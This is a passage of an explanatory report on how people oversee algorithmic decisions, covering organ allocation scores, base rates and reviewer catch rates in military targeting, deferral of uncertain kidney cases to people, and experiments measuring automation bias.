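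Narayanan and colleagues suspect that the early improvement came partly from sharing livers nationally, which began at the same time. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effects of the two changes. A fall in total deaths is also not evidence against the complaint about age, because the deaths of a 30-year-old and a 70-year-old count equally in the total.

### Why the surgeon could not see it, and who could

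A surgeon has 45 minutes to answer an offer and can accept the liver only for the patient named in it. That patient is usually very ill and likely to benefit, so accepting is often the right decision. The faulty ranking harms a different patient, who was placed too low to get an offer. Refusing the liver would not help that patient, because it would go to the next person on the same list.

A surgeon also sees too few offers to notice a pattern. The 2,389 transplants average about 45 a year for each of Britain's seven centres. Patients with liver cancer made up 20% of adults joining the non-emergency list in the year before the launch. Suppose a fair formula would give them 20% of these livers, and one surgeon handles nine of the 45. The chance that none of the nine goes to a cancer patient is 0.8⁹, or 13%, so a year without one would not look strange. For the whole centre, the chance is 0.8⁴⁵,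 less than one in 20,000. A centre that kept count could have become suspicious within a year, and NHSBT could have done so sooner because it had the national figures.

Doctors who look after waiting patients for months are better placed to check the ranking than the surgeon on call, because they can see which patients never get an offer. But they can't tell from their own clinic whether the patients who did get livers were sicker. To find that out, they would need data from the national registry or a copy of the formula.

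Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist who co-wrote the *Lancet* letter, worked with colleagues to build a web calculator that let anyone work out a score. Meredith used it to find out how much her age counted against her. She could do this by changing the inputs and looking at the result, without needing to understand the statistics.

### Tests before launch and during use

Finding the cancer error would have taken little effort. Before launch, liver specialists can write down which way each input should move each prediction. Testers then take a realistic patient, change one input and check whether the prediction moves that way. They need to repeat this for thousands of simulated patients, because an error may appear only with certain combinations of inputs. The tests should also include changes that switch a patient from one model to another. Attia and colleagues ran essentially this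 test five years after the launch.

Varying one input at a time is less conclusive for age. Most doctors would expect an older patient to die sooner, so the prediction moves in the right direction, and the dispute is about how far it should move. Testers can measure the size of the effect, as the Edinburgh researchers did, but they then have to check it against what happened to real patients.

Comparing groups can reveal faults that nobody thought to look for. Before the new scheme's launch, Allen and colleagues simulated it on patients whose data had not been used to build the models, and judged it by total deaths and years of life. But a total can improve while one group does worse. If deaths fall from 85 to 60 among most patients and rise from 15 to 25 among those with cancer, total deaths still fall from 100 to 85. Results are therefore needed for each age group and diagnosis, both in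 the simulation and in the registry once the scheme is running.

A gap between groups can have an innocent explanation, so the comparison should be between equally ill patients and must include those who never received an offer. Outcomes also take time to accumulate. The higher rate of death and deterioration among cancer patients emerged from three years of data, and people were being harmed during that time, so there is good reason to test as much as possible before launch.

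Neither test would necessarily expose the five-year limit. A model could predict five-year survival perfectly and still leave out the other 40 years of a young patient's life. To find this kind of fault, someone has to compare the quantity that the formula predicts, called the target variable, with the scheme's aims. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* gives these as more years of life from donated livers and fewer deaths on the waiting list. The patient group of 2015 could see without data that a five-year cap would miscount the years of life gained. Statisticians could then have recalculated the ranking with a rough ten-year limit and listed the patients whose rank changed.

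Narayanan and colleagues argue that official explanations of the score direct people's attention to the wrong thing, because they focus on the inputs and contain little about the target. The official list of inputs can also mislead, because it still includes whether a patient is in hospital, although in May 2023 NHSBT set that factor's weight to zero for patients without cancer.

Tests also need repeating whenever anyone changes the software. In September 2019 an update to the kidney and pancreas schemes introduced an untested change to the liver scheme, which altered how many patients appeared on the ranked list. NHSBT removed the change after eight days. Staff could probably have caught it before the update went live by testing the new software on a fixed set of invented patients whose correct ranking they already knew.

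### The planned replacement

In 2025, a committee set up to review the scheme proposed replacing the score. Its draft recommendations appear in *NLOS*, a response from PSC Support, a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile-duct disease that often begins in early adulthood. The committee wanted a simpler score based on need that included quality of life and did not use age as an "unadjusted variable". It also recommended a calculator that patients could use, extra points for some diagnoses and an immediate right of appeal.

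Ranking patients by need would probably lose little, because survival after transplant plays only a small part in the present ranking. How to treat age is a harder choice. If age does predict death on the waiting list, a formula that ignores it will let some older patients die who would have received a liver under the current one. Rather than simply drop age, Narayanan and colleagues would prefer better data, or a rule that keeps the ages of recipients close to a balance society has chosen. Quality of life is also hard to add, because the committee found few validated ways to measure it in these patients.

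NHSBT's policy of October 2025 still ranked patients by the Transplant Benefit Score. By December the review was complete, and Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that Ian Rowe, who co-wrote the *Lancet* letter, and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. PSC Support wants centres to keep their discretion over livers from donors whose hearts had stopped until the new scheme has proved fair, because doctors have used that discretion to help patients whom the score disadvantages. The charity has reason to be cautious because, according to the review, NHSBT had left some agreed changes to the present scheme unimplemented for more than five years.

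## Choosing which cases the machine settles and which go to a person

Some errors remain even with good records and a well-tested formula, and few organisations have enough competent people to examine every recommendation closely. Someone therefore has to decide which cases the machine may settle and which need a person. That decision depends partly on arithmetic that most people get wrong by intuition, especially when the machine is searching for something rare.

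### Searching for something rare

In a hypothetical population of a million people, 2% are combatants. A system flags 90% of the combatants and wrongly flags 1% of the civilians, which comes to 18,000 combatants and 9,800 civilians. About 35% of the people it flags are civilians, even though it classified 99% of civilians correctly.

The list contains so many civilians because they outnumber combatants by 49 to one, and even a small fraction of them is a lot of people. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) calls this the base-rate trap. The base rate is the share of the people searched who are targets. If it were 1% instead of 2%, the same system would flag more civilians (9,900) than combatants (9,000).

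The system could wrongly flag only about 0.2% of civilians if it were to find 90% of the combatants and civilians were to make up just a tenth of the original list. Narrowing the search may be easier than improving the system. Used only on 1,000 people seen at a military base, half of them combatants, the unimproved system would flag 450 combatants and five civilians. An accuracy figure from one setting is therefore a poor guide to how many errors a list will contain in another.

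### Adding a reviewer

Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 flagged people, 100 of them flagged wrongly, which is about the error rate that officers reported for Lavender. The reviewer catches 30% of the errors and rejects 5% of the correct flags. That makes 75 rejections, 30 of them correct. The reviewer approves the other 925 people, of whom 70 are civilians, so the review reduces the share of errors from 10% to 7.6%.

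The table shows what happens when one of these numbers improves and the others stay the same.

| Change | Approved | Wrongly approved | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 925 | 70 | 7.6% |
| The reviewer stops rejecting correct flags | 970 | 70 | 7.2% |
| The reviewer catches 60% of errors instead of 30% | 895 | 40 | 4.5% |
| The machine makes 50 errors per 1,000 flags instead of 100 | About 938 | 35 | 3.7% |

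The number of people wrongly approved as targets is the number wrongly flagged multiplied by the share of those errors that the reviewer misses. A reviewer who rejects fewer correct flags keeps more valid targets but does not protect any more civilians. Halving the machine's errors halves the wrong approvals. To get the same result from the reviewer alone, the catch rate (the share of errors the reviewer catches) would have to rise from 30% to 65%. A 10% cut in the machine's errors helps more than a 10% relative increase in the catch rate when reviewers catch fewer than half of the errors, and helps less when they catch more than half.

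Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, argues that an armed force should first measure how often its system flags civilians, because the value of any further precaution depends on that rate. Halving the error rate removes 100 errors from every 1,000 flags if two in ten are wrong, but only five if one in 100 is wrong, in which case the same effort might do more good elsewhere.

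Wolf also says a reviewer can catch errors by looking at some of the machine's data and asking whether the result seems plausible, or by checking something the machine has not used. Wolf doubts that the time military operations usually allow is enough for anyone to retrace how a complex system reached its result, so a reviewer's best chance of catching many errors is probably to have new information.

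### What a stricter threshold costs

Raising the threshold is the quickest way to reduce the machine's errors, but the machine then misses more real targets. Wolf gives an example in which 99% of people who show every suspicious characteristic are targets, but only half of all targets show every one. If the machine flagged only people who showed them all, it would flag 10,000 combatants and about 100 civilians in the invented million. It would flag about 9,700 fewer civilians than the original system but miss 8,000 more combatants.

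How many real targets a system misses when its threshold is raised depends on where the threshold already is. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* models a system that flags anyone who matches at least a set number of attributes. As that number rises, false flags fall very quickly. The system still finds most real targets until the required number exceeds what a real target typically matches, and then it loses them quickly too. A commander who can see both curves might find a stricter threshold that misses very few additional targets, but a list of names alone doesn't show whether raising the threshold would miss few more or many.

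A single threshold also treats a case just above it the same as one far above it. An alternative is deferral, in which the machine settles the clear cases at either end and passes the rest to a person or another process.

### Which cases to hand over

Simple rules based on the machine's score, such as giving a person the cases it is least sure about, can fail when the experts are specialised or when new cases differ from the old ones. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) traces the study of systems that decline to answer back to work by Chow in 1957, which did not consider who would receive the case. Research on "learning to defer", which began with Madras and colleagues in 2018, also considers how well that person is expected to perform.

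An invented example shows how. An analyst has time to examine 100 of 200 images, half taken by day and half by night.

| | Day images correct | Night images correct |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | 95 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Analyst | 99 of 100 | 55 of 100 |

The machine's confidence is lowest on the night images. If the analyst takes those, the two together get 150 images right, fewer than the 155 the machine would get alone. If the analyst takes the day images, they get 159. The best cases to hand over are those where the person improves most on the machine, and identifying them requires measuring the person's performance as well as the machine's. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) notes that research on learning to defer usually models the human expert's performance explicitly.

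Handing the whole case to a person may also waste the machine's analysis. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) describes software that has a patient's vital signs but not the medical history, which a person has to collect by talking to the patient. In its example, the vital signs leave two equally likely answers, so the software alone is right half the time. With the history, it is always right. Here it works best for the person to supply the history and let the software recalculate. The same approach would suit a transplant surgeon who learns by telephone that a kidney is damaged, provided the formula has an input for that information.

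Some organisations use fixed triggers instead of prediction. Eurotransplant, which allocates organs in eight European countries, leaves its standard kidney procedure when five centres have refused a kidney because of its quality or something about the donor, according to *The ETKidney simulator* (2025). Nearby centres then receive the offer at the same time and can each put forward two patients. The kidney goes to whichever of these patients ranked highest on the original list. Eurotransplant begins a further "rescue" procedure only if that fails or the kidney is about to be lost.

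Palantir sells a rule-based check that searches the area around a proposed target for schools, hospitals and other civilian buildings. Operators have to consult the results, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* The search always includes the global no-strike list, and the military customer chooses the other sources.

Anyone can check afterwards whether a fixed trigger was met, without having to trust a model. But Eurotransplant's trigger takes effect only after five refusals, and the kidney deteriorates in the meantime. A good prediction could identify a kidney likely to be refused at the start.

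### The Arbitrator's outcome and costs

In an October 2026 study, Pollack and colleagues built a system to make that prediction. Their Arbitrator recommends whether a US kidney should stay on the match run or leave it for out-of-sequence allocation, and it defers when there is too little evidence. They trained it on records of kidneys offered in 2016–2019 and from 2023 to June 2025.

The Arbitrator estimates the probability, p, that a hospital will accept the kidney for one of the first 100 patients on the list. The researchers chose 100 because about 90% of the kidneys that hospitals ever accepted had been accepted by then. Of the kidneys still unplaced, 58% were discarded, compared with 20% of all kidneys. Yu and colleagues also describe position 100 as part of the commonly used definition of a hard-to-place kidney. In 2024, procurement organisations that left the list typically did so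 at number 29, before they had shown that the kidney was hard to place by that definition.

Two mistakes are possible. Keeping a kidney on the list when no early patient will take it has a cost of 1. Taking a kidney off the list when an early patient would have taken it has a cost of β, because it bypasses people without need. The expected costs are:

cost of staying = 1 − p

cost of leaving = β × p

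The two are equal when p = 1/(1 + β). Above this threshold the kidney should stay on the list, and below it the kidney should leave. Pollack and colleagues mainly use a β of 0.5, which treats a needless bypass as half as bad as keeping a hard-to-place kidney on the list and puts the threshold at 2/3. Someone who thought a needless bypass was twice as bad would set β at 2, and the threshold would fall to 1/3. The right value depends on how much fairness to the patients on the list is worth, which no one can learn from the records.

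A β of 0.5 also gives bypassed patients less weight than it seems to. The penalty of 1 applies to every kidney without an early taker, but only 58% of those were discarded. Even if leaving the list had saved all the discarded kidneys, a needless bypass would count as only 0.29 of a wasted kidney (0.5 × 0.58), and it would count for less if leaving the list had saved fewer.

### How much evidence is enough

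Nobody knows p exactly, so the Arbitrator looks at what happened to similar kidneys. Its rules define groups, such as badly scarred kidneys with a KDPI above 90.5%. For each group, Pollack and colleagues counted how many kidneys had found an early patient, using 21,573 kidneys that had played no part in forming the rules. They then calculated a 99% Wilson interval, a range of plausible values for the group's true rate:

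(r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here n is the number of similar kidneys, r is the share placed early, and z is about 2.576 for a 99% interval. The rule supports staying on the list if the whole interval is above the threshold, leaving the list if the whole interval is below it, and neither if the interval includes it.

Suppose hospitals placed 60 of 100 similar kidneys early. The interval, about 0.47 to 0.72, includes 2/3, so the true rate could be above or below 2/3 and the case is deferred to a person. If hospitals placed 600 of 1,000 early, the share is the same but the interval narrows to about 0.56 to 0.64. This is entirely below 2/3, so the recommendation is to go out of sequence. Under current US rules, procurement staff could follow that recommendation only with an approved protocol.

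In the second case, 600 of the 1,000 kidneys would have gone to an early patient anyway. The machine recommends removal because removing all 1,000 from the list gives a total loss of 300, compared with 400 for keeping them all. The interval shows that the group average is well established, but the outcome for any one kidney is still close to even odds. A surgeon or coordinator who knows something specific about the kidney could therefore improve on the recommendation, yet the machine would settle this case without them.

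The Arbitrator combines two models. One is a decision tree, which puts every kidney into exactly one group. The other is a set of 80 overlapping rules taken from a random forest, which is a large collection of such trees. A kidney may match several of these rules, and the second model supports an action only if every rule the kidney matches supports it. The Arbitrator recommends an action when both models support it, or when one supports it and the other is undecided. It defers when both are undecided or they support opposite actions.

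### What the kidney study found

Pollack and colleagues tested the Arbitrator on another 21,574 kidneys. It made a recommendation for 93.5% of them and deferred the other 6.5%. In the table, "correct" means that a kidney kept on the list found an early patient, or that a kidney sent out of sequence had not found one.

| Basis for the decision | Kidneys | Share | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models agreed | 17,121 | 79.4% | 84.9% |
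| Decision tree only | 1,689 | 7.8% | 56.5% |
| Rule set only | 1,371 | 6.4% | 60.6% |
| Deferred | 1,393 | 6.5% | 70.4%, by a third model |

The researchers gave the deferred kidneys to XGBoost, a more complex model whose reasoning is hard to inspect, as a stand-in for a human expert. The 70.4% is XGBoost's result. The study tests a way of sorting cases, but it does not show how well a surgeon or coordinator would have judged the deferred ones.

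The Arbitrator did worst on kidneys that it did not defer and for which only one model supported an action. This is partly deliberate, because a threshold of 2/3 allows many needless departures from the list in order to catch more kidneys at risk. But XGBoost, using the same threshold, was right on about 65% of those kidneys. Deferring them too would raise the share deferred to 20.6%, and would lower the average cost per kidney from 0.143 to 0.135 if the reviewers did as well as XGBoost. That looks like a better division of work for an organisation with enough reviewers.

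Overall, the Arbitrator classified 80.2% of the kidneys correctly, compared with 81.5% for XGBoost alone and 74.4% for a simple rule that keeps a kidney on the list if its KDPI is 85% or less. The Arbitrator is slightly less accurate than XGBoost, but people can read and challenge its rules before anyone uses them. The error rates imply that it would have sent about 8,000 of the test kidneys out of sequence, including about 2,400 (30%) that had in fact found a patient among the first 100.

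The most attractive result is that the Arbitrator would have sent 1,920 of the test's 2,738 discarded kidneys with a KDPI below 85% out of sequence. Pollack and colleagues project that about 3,700 of the 8,418 kidneys that went unused in 2023 could have been candidates for faster placement and "potentially saved". But a flagged kidney is saved only if a hospital accepts it in time, and the Arbitrator does not suggest which hospital to call. The projection is better read as an upper limit on what this system could save from that group. The true number could be much lower, because there is little evidence that placing kidneys out of sequence reduces waste.

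### Learning from what surgeons did

The Arbitrator learned which kidneys surgeons had accepted, and those may not be the same kidneys that were worth accepting. *Improving deceased donor kidney utilization* found that kidneys with a similar predicted risk of going unused were more likely to be wasted under some groups of procurement organisations than under others. A model trained on such records can rate a kidney as poor because of an organisation's habits, even when the kidney has no defect.

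Those habits also change. In 2016–2019, hospitals accepted 71.8% of the study's kidneys early, but in 2023–2025 they accepted only 57.8% early. Pollack and colleagues let the models use the year of recovery, which helps to explain past records, but a rule that applies only to kidneys recovered up to 2019 can't be used for a new kidney. They also left out donors with any recorded out-of-sequence placement. Such placements had become common by 2024, so the data represents recent practice least well.

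Even the outcome is partly inferred, because the records do not show whether an acceptance was for the left or the right kidney. When a donor had one early acceptance and hospitals eventually transplanted both kidneys, the researchers counted both as early. They inferred the outcome in this or a similar way for 23% of donors.

Pollack and colleagues tried to find rules that merely repeat old habits. They asked an AI agent based on GPT-6 to compare the Arbitrator's 113 rules with medical research. The agent kept 62, referred 43 to physicians and proposed reversing eight. Six of those eight sent kidneys out of sequence because of high creatinine, a possible sign of acute injury. But studies of selected transplanted kidneys suggest that such an injury does not necessarily shorten a kidney's life. The agent chose its own papers and criteria, and the researchers leave clinical validation to future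 work.

Reversing those rules would be right only if surgeons also began accepting these kidneys. The research may show that they should, but the consequences of the Arbitrator's decisions depend on whether they will. If surgeons go on refusing, keeping such a kidney on the list could waste it, as Pollack and colleagues acknowledge for one of the eight rules. It would make more sense to show surgeons the research first and reverse the rule once acceptances had risen.

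### Whether deferral could work in targeting

A kidney's record shows whether a hospital accepted it, usually within a day or two. Armed forces learn the truth about a target far less regularly. A strike can destroy the evidence, and nobody may investigate a person whom the software passed over. It can even be unclear whether software contributed to the result. When asked about civilian deaths in reported AI-assisted strikes in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon said it could not determine whether AI had been used, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*.

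An armed force could instead train a system on past approvals, which it has in large numbers. The system would then predict what officers approve. If officers had approved targets after only a glance, the system would learn to reproduce those hasty decisions, and a narrow interval would show only that the officers had been consistent. Responsible Statecraft makes the related point that claims of precision assume the training data accurately reflects the categories it is meant to describe.

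Targeting also requires far more evidence because of the harm a wrong strike does. Suppose that a wrong strike is 99 times as bad as a missed target. By the same reasoning as for kidneys, a strike is justified only if the target is valid with a probability of at least 99%. Analysts would need at least 657 comparable past targets for the whole of a 99% Wilson interval to lie above that figure. They would also need to know whether each target was valid, and the system must have been right about all of them. The interval also assumes that the next target resembles the earlier ones, which an enemy has every reason to prevent.

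Deferral is more promising for narrower questions that analysts can answer without a strike, such as whether a building is still military. Analysts could thoroughly investigate a random sample of buildings, using recent images and other sources, and compare the software's answers with their findings. They would also have to measure their own accuracy on the cases the software defers, much as Kahn and colleagues tested West Point cadets on a hypothetical identification task.

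The software should be able to put a target on hold but not to approve one. A mistaken hold causes a delay, and an analyst can lift it, but nobody can reverse a mistaken strike. Kidneys, however, deteriorate while they wait, so a kidney that the software refers to a person should stay on the match run, with coordinators still making offers, until that person decides otherwise.

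## Testing whether reviewers defer too much or too little

Finding out how reviewers treat a machine's advice requires giving them advice that is known to be wrong. In ordinary work, the right answer may never be known, and a reviewer who agrees with the machine may have checked carefully or not at all.

In the standard experiment, a person looks at a case and gives an answer, then sees a recommendation and either keeps the first answer or changes it. The experimenter makes the recommendation right in some cases and wrong in others. With two possible answers, there are four situations.

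| First answer | Advice | Person keeps the answer | Person changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct refusal | Commission error |
| Wrong | Right | Wrongful refusal | The advice corrects a mistake |
| Right | Right | Agreement | The person spoils a right answer |
| Wrong | Wrong | Both make the same mistake | The person recovers by luck or second thoughts |

Only cases where the person and the machine disagree show how far the person defers. Among people who first answer correctly and then receive wrong advice, the rate of commission errors is the share who switch to the wrong answer. Among people who first answer incorrectly and then receive correct advice, the rate of wrongful refusal is the share who keep their original answer.

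This experiment can't measure omission errors, because participants must look at every case before any advice appears and so can't wait for an alert. Skipping the checking is the weak form of automation bias, and answering first also removes much of the temptation to do it. A commander who opens a list that Maven has already ranked hasn't judged the cases first. A good result in the experiment therefore shows that people stick to a judgment once they have made it, but they might not have made one unprompted.

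### Missed alarms in a flight simulator

To measure omission errors, researchers need a longer task with an aid that normally alerts users to problems. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied such tasks in the 1990s. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and reporting their position at points on a map.

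Half of the students also had an automated monitor that announced events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, it missed six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the monitor could be wrong and that the gauges were always right.

Students with the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the monitor also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen, and 23% of these students followed all six. Yet they handled more events correctly overall, about 89% compared with 84%, because the monitor was usually right.

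These students underestimated the monitor's accuracy, guessing that its instructions were right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Asking reviewers how much they trust a system is therefore a poor substitute for observing how they use it.

### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran the standard experiment with 1,000 adults from each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. They had five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, then ten test rounds with seven or ten seconds to answer. The aircraft were harder to make out in the last five rounds.

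After most answers, participants received advice that the experimenters attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The experimenters described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing and training. Half of the advice was wrong. In about one in nine rounds, participants got no advice and could not change their answer.

People changed their answers 23% of the time when they could. They did so three or four percentage points more often in the harder rounds, and less than two points more often when the adviser was described as extensively tested. People followed the human most readily among well-tested advisers, but preferred the algorithm among those still in training.

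Horowitz and Kahn were mainly interested in how people's background in AI affected their reliance on it. They combined each person's knowledge, familiarity and experience into one score. The estimated chance of changing an answer on an algorithm's advice was 20% for people with the lowest scores, rose to 25% as scores increased, and then fell to 16% at the highest scores. They interpret this to mean that people who know nothing about AI distrust it, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot strike a better balance.

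The figures fit that interpretation but don't establish it. A person who changes 16% of their answers might be picking out the good advice or refusing good and bad advice alike. The 16% also depends heavily on the curve the researchers fitted, because few people were at the top of the scale. The average score was 0.23 out of 1, and only 25 people answered both knowledge questions fully correctly.

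Most participants were also bad at the task. They averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, or 53%, when guessing would give 50%. Someone who can barely tell the aircraft apart has good reason to accept help from an extensively tested adviser. The advice was no more accurate than guessing, but participants could not have known that from the descriptions.

### West Point cadets and civilians

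In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison covers the easier rounds, in which participants could check the algorithm's advice against the visible shape of the wings and tail.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
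|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Easier trials with an algorithm's advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice, share of all these trials | 3.9% (20) | 9.0% (143) |
| Followed wrong advice, share of wrong-advice trials, adjusted | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice, share of all these trials | 44.4% (229) | 45.1% (718) |

The figures of 3.9% and 9.0% understate how often participants followed wrong advice when they received it, because they include trials where the advice was right, which were about half the total. If the cadets received wrong advice in about 258 trials, their 20 errors give a rate of 7.8%. Kahn and colleagues analysed the wrong-advice trials separately, adjusting for age, sex, practice accuracy and attitudes to AI, and estimated rates of 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for civilians (15.0%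 to 21.3%).

Even these rates include people whose first answer was already wrong, and who had no right answer to give up. If first answers were as accurate in the test as in practice, the cadets would have started with the right answer in about 199 of their wrong-advice trials, and the civilians in about 414 of 796. On that rough estimate, wrong advice misled the cadets in about 10% of those trials and the civilians in about 35%.

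The figure of about 45% for rejecting correct advice is much less reliable. Kahn and colleagues say they analyzed only advice that contradicted the cadet's first answer. But 236 cadets with five easier rounds each, and an algorithm's advice in four ninths of those rounds, would make about 524 trials, so the 516 analyzed appear to be nearly all of them. The 229 supposed rejections would then be almost nine tenths of the trials with correct advice. Since cadets were right 77% of the time during practice, most of them probably had the right answer already and had no reason to change it.

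The 45% is therefore better understood as the share of trials in which correct advice changed nothing, for whatever reason. It doesn't show that cadets and civilians were equally averse to algorithms, or that either group refused good advice more readily than it followed bad advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the machine from participants' confidence in their own answers.

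The difference in following wrong advice is better supported, but its cause is unclear. West Point teaches its cadets about AI and military decisions, and Kahn and colleagues think this may explain their better performance. The cadets were also much better at identifying aircraft, and adjusting for five practice rounds can remove only part of that advantage. They took the test three years after the civilians, when AI had become far more familiar. Only 45% of those invited took part.

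One result does suggest that the cadets used good judgment. They changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the civilians treated the two almost the same. The cadets were also less inclined than the civilians to believe that AI is more accurate than people, although they were more enthusiastic about its benefits.

### Trainee officers who ignored the labels

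Australian researchers found no sign of deference in a more realistic task. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked 81 trainee officers to protect a patrol with a remotely controlled gun. Each trainee watched 12 filmed scenes of about 20 seconds in which a stranger approached. They could click the mouse to shoot, but only after positively identifying hostile intent.

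The stranger carried a weapon in some scenes and a harmless object, such as a camera, in others. Some scenes had correct labels imitating those of object-recognition software, some had incorrect ones, and others had none. Neither the presence nor the accuracy of the labels made a statistically significant difference to whether trainees decided correctly.

If the researchers used an ordinary logistic model, their estimates for the clearer footage imply that trainees decided correctly about 93% of the time when the stranger held a rifle but only about 29% of the time when the stranger held a camera, so they usually shot the person with the camera. A correct label could have prevented many of those mistakes, which means the trainees were not already doing well without it.

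The researchers told the trainees before the test that labels could be wrong. Dobos and colleagues suggest that this warning may have led some to ignore the labels altogether, and that people may also prefer what they can see for themselves. The experiment was too small to rule out a difference of several percentage points. The trainees could also see the scene directly, whereas an officer who sees only a database entry may rely on the software far more.

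### Experiments with kidney offers

Some of the best evidence from transplantation comes from real decisions. On 26 March 2012, the US system began showing the KDPI, a score for how long a kidney is expected to last, with each offer. Stubblefield (2024), in *Information Processing*, used records of all 28 million kidney offers over five years to see what changed. Surgeons could already see the donor facts used to calculate the score, so it added no new information.

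Surgeons nevertheless began to follow the score. The gap in acceptance between kidneys that scored well and those that scored badly widened. Low-quality kidneys needed more offers before someone accepted them, although the share that went unused did not rise relative to better kidneys. Surgeons typically made these decisions within an hour and with patients' lives at stake, conditions that a simulation cannot reproduce.

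We can't tell from the records how much of this deference was a mistake. Following the score might improve the decisions of a surgeon who used to give too much weight to a donor's age, but it might lead another surgeon to turn down a kidney that a closer look at the donor would have given reason to accept. Researchers would need to know how the refused kidneys would have performed to tell these cases apart.

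*An experiment on the impact of predictive analytics on kidney offers* (McCulloh, Stewart and colleagues, 2023) tested a different kind of advice on 53 transplant professionals. According to OPTN's *Predictive Analytics in DonorNet*, the group included 21 surgeons and 25 coordinators or administrators, and each participant considered 16 simulated offers. The researchers varied whether participants saw predictions of how long the patient would wait for a better kidney and how likely the patient was to die first.

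The predictions made participants more confident and brought their decisions closer together. A graph of the patient's chances of survival sped up decisions without changing them. None of this shows that the decisions were better. People who trust a wrong prediction will also agree with each other and feel confident.

The Organ Donation and Transplantation Alliance's *Transplant Decision Making Tools* (2023), slides from a webinar with members of the project team, makes the stronger claim that the predictions reduced the error rate. But the patients were simulated and had no real outcomes, so an "error" must mean a departure from an answer someone had judged correct. The experiment also compared ways of showing predictions rather than correct and incorrect predictions, so it can't show how often a surgeon would follow an incorrect one.

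Fifteen transplant programmes then began using the tool in 2022, and their acceptance rate for offers viewed on the mobile system rose from 16.8% to 19.7%, according to UNOS, which developed the tool with Accenture. The pilot paired each programme with a similar one that did not have the tool, which is a sound way to test whether the tool caused a change. But a higher acceptance rate is an improvement only if the additional kidneys were worth accepting.

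### What clinical trials leave out

Medicine has produced more randomised trials of this kind than any other field. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 trials of algorithms that assist people and found that 149 were medical. Recent medical trials have tested software for planning stroke care and language models that help doctors diagnose patients.

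A trial that only compares results with and without the software can show that it helps, but not whether doctors catch its mistakes. Suppose that doctors alone diagnose 800 of 1,000 patients correctly, and that the software gets 900 right. If the doctors accept everything it recommends, the trial will show an improvement of ten percentage points, even though their review caught none of its errors.

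Recording each doctor's answer before and after the advice avoids this problem. It let Rosbach and colleagues see when a pathologist had replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one. Trials of new medical software could collect the same information at little extra cost, at least for a sample of cases.

### How far the results apply to real decisions

The machine is wrong at a different rate in the experiments with aircraft than in real work. Lyell and Coiera, in a 2016 review quoted by Kahn and colleagues, reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. This makes sense, because someone who rarely catches a mistake has little reason to keep looking.

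A more accurate machine can be safer overall even if its reviewer catches a smaller share of its errors. Suppose a machine makes 100 errors in 1,000 recommendations and the reviewer follows half of those errors, so 50 get through. An improved version makes only 20 errors, but the reviewer has grown used to its being right and follows 18. Fewer errors get through, but the organisation now relies almost entirely on the machine, because the reviewer stops only two errors in 1,000 recommendations.

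In a test where half of the advice is wrong, reviewers may notice and become more careful than they would be at work. A realistic test needs mostly good advice, which makes it longer. If the machine is wrong 5% of the time, a reviewer has to judge about 200 cases to see ten errors. Even ten errors are too few to assess one person. A reviewer who follows one of the ten could have a true rate of following wrong advice anywhere from about 2% to 40%, by the Wilson formula that Pollack and colleagues used for kidneys, here at 95% confidence. If twenty reviewers together follow 20 of 200 errors, the range for the group is about 7% to 15%, or somewhat wider if the reviewers differ a lot from one another.

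Misidentifying an aircraft in an experiment doesn't put anyone's life at risk. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people became more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rose, so the experiments may exaggerate how readily people would follow one in combat. But fear and urgency could also lead a soldier to accept the machine's answer without checking it. The aircraft test offers some support for this, because people changed their answers more often when the task was harder and they had less information.

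The cadet survey also didn't test the effect of fatigue. Cadets typically finished it in 12 minutes, while a transplant surgeon may get an organ offer in the middle of the night after a full day's work. A hospital could test this fairly easily by sending practice offers to on-call surgeons at different hours and comparing their answers. It would need to label the offers clearly as practice so that nobody prepared a patient for surgery.

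The participants also had no superiors to disappoint. The experimenters introduced the adviser as a member of the team, and participants faced no penalty for refusing its advice. A junior officer may find it much harder to refuse a recommendation that a colonel wants to act on. Kahn and colleagues call for similar experiments with non-commissioned officers and officers later in their careers. They also suggest testing whole teams to see what happens when an organisation instructs people, through its procedures, to trust the software.

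Horowitz and Kahn saw no reason to expect the public to perform differently from the personnel who identify aircraft in practice. The West Point results are a good reason to doubt this, because the cadets were much more accurate and followed wrong advice about half as often. The safest course is to test the people who will do the reviewing, with the software and time limits they will have.

### Measuring how reviewers change with use

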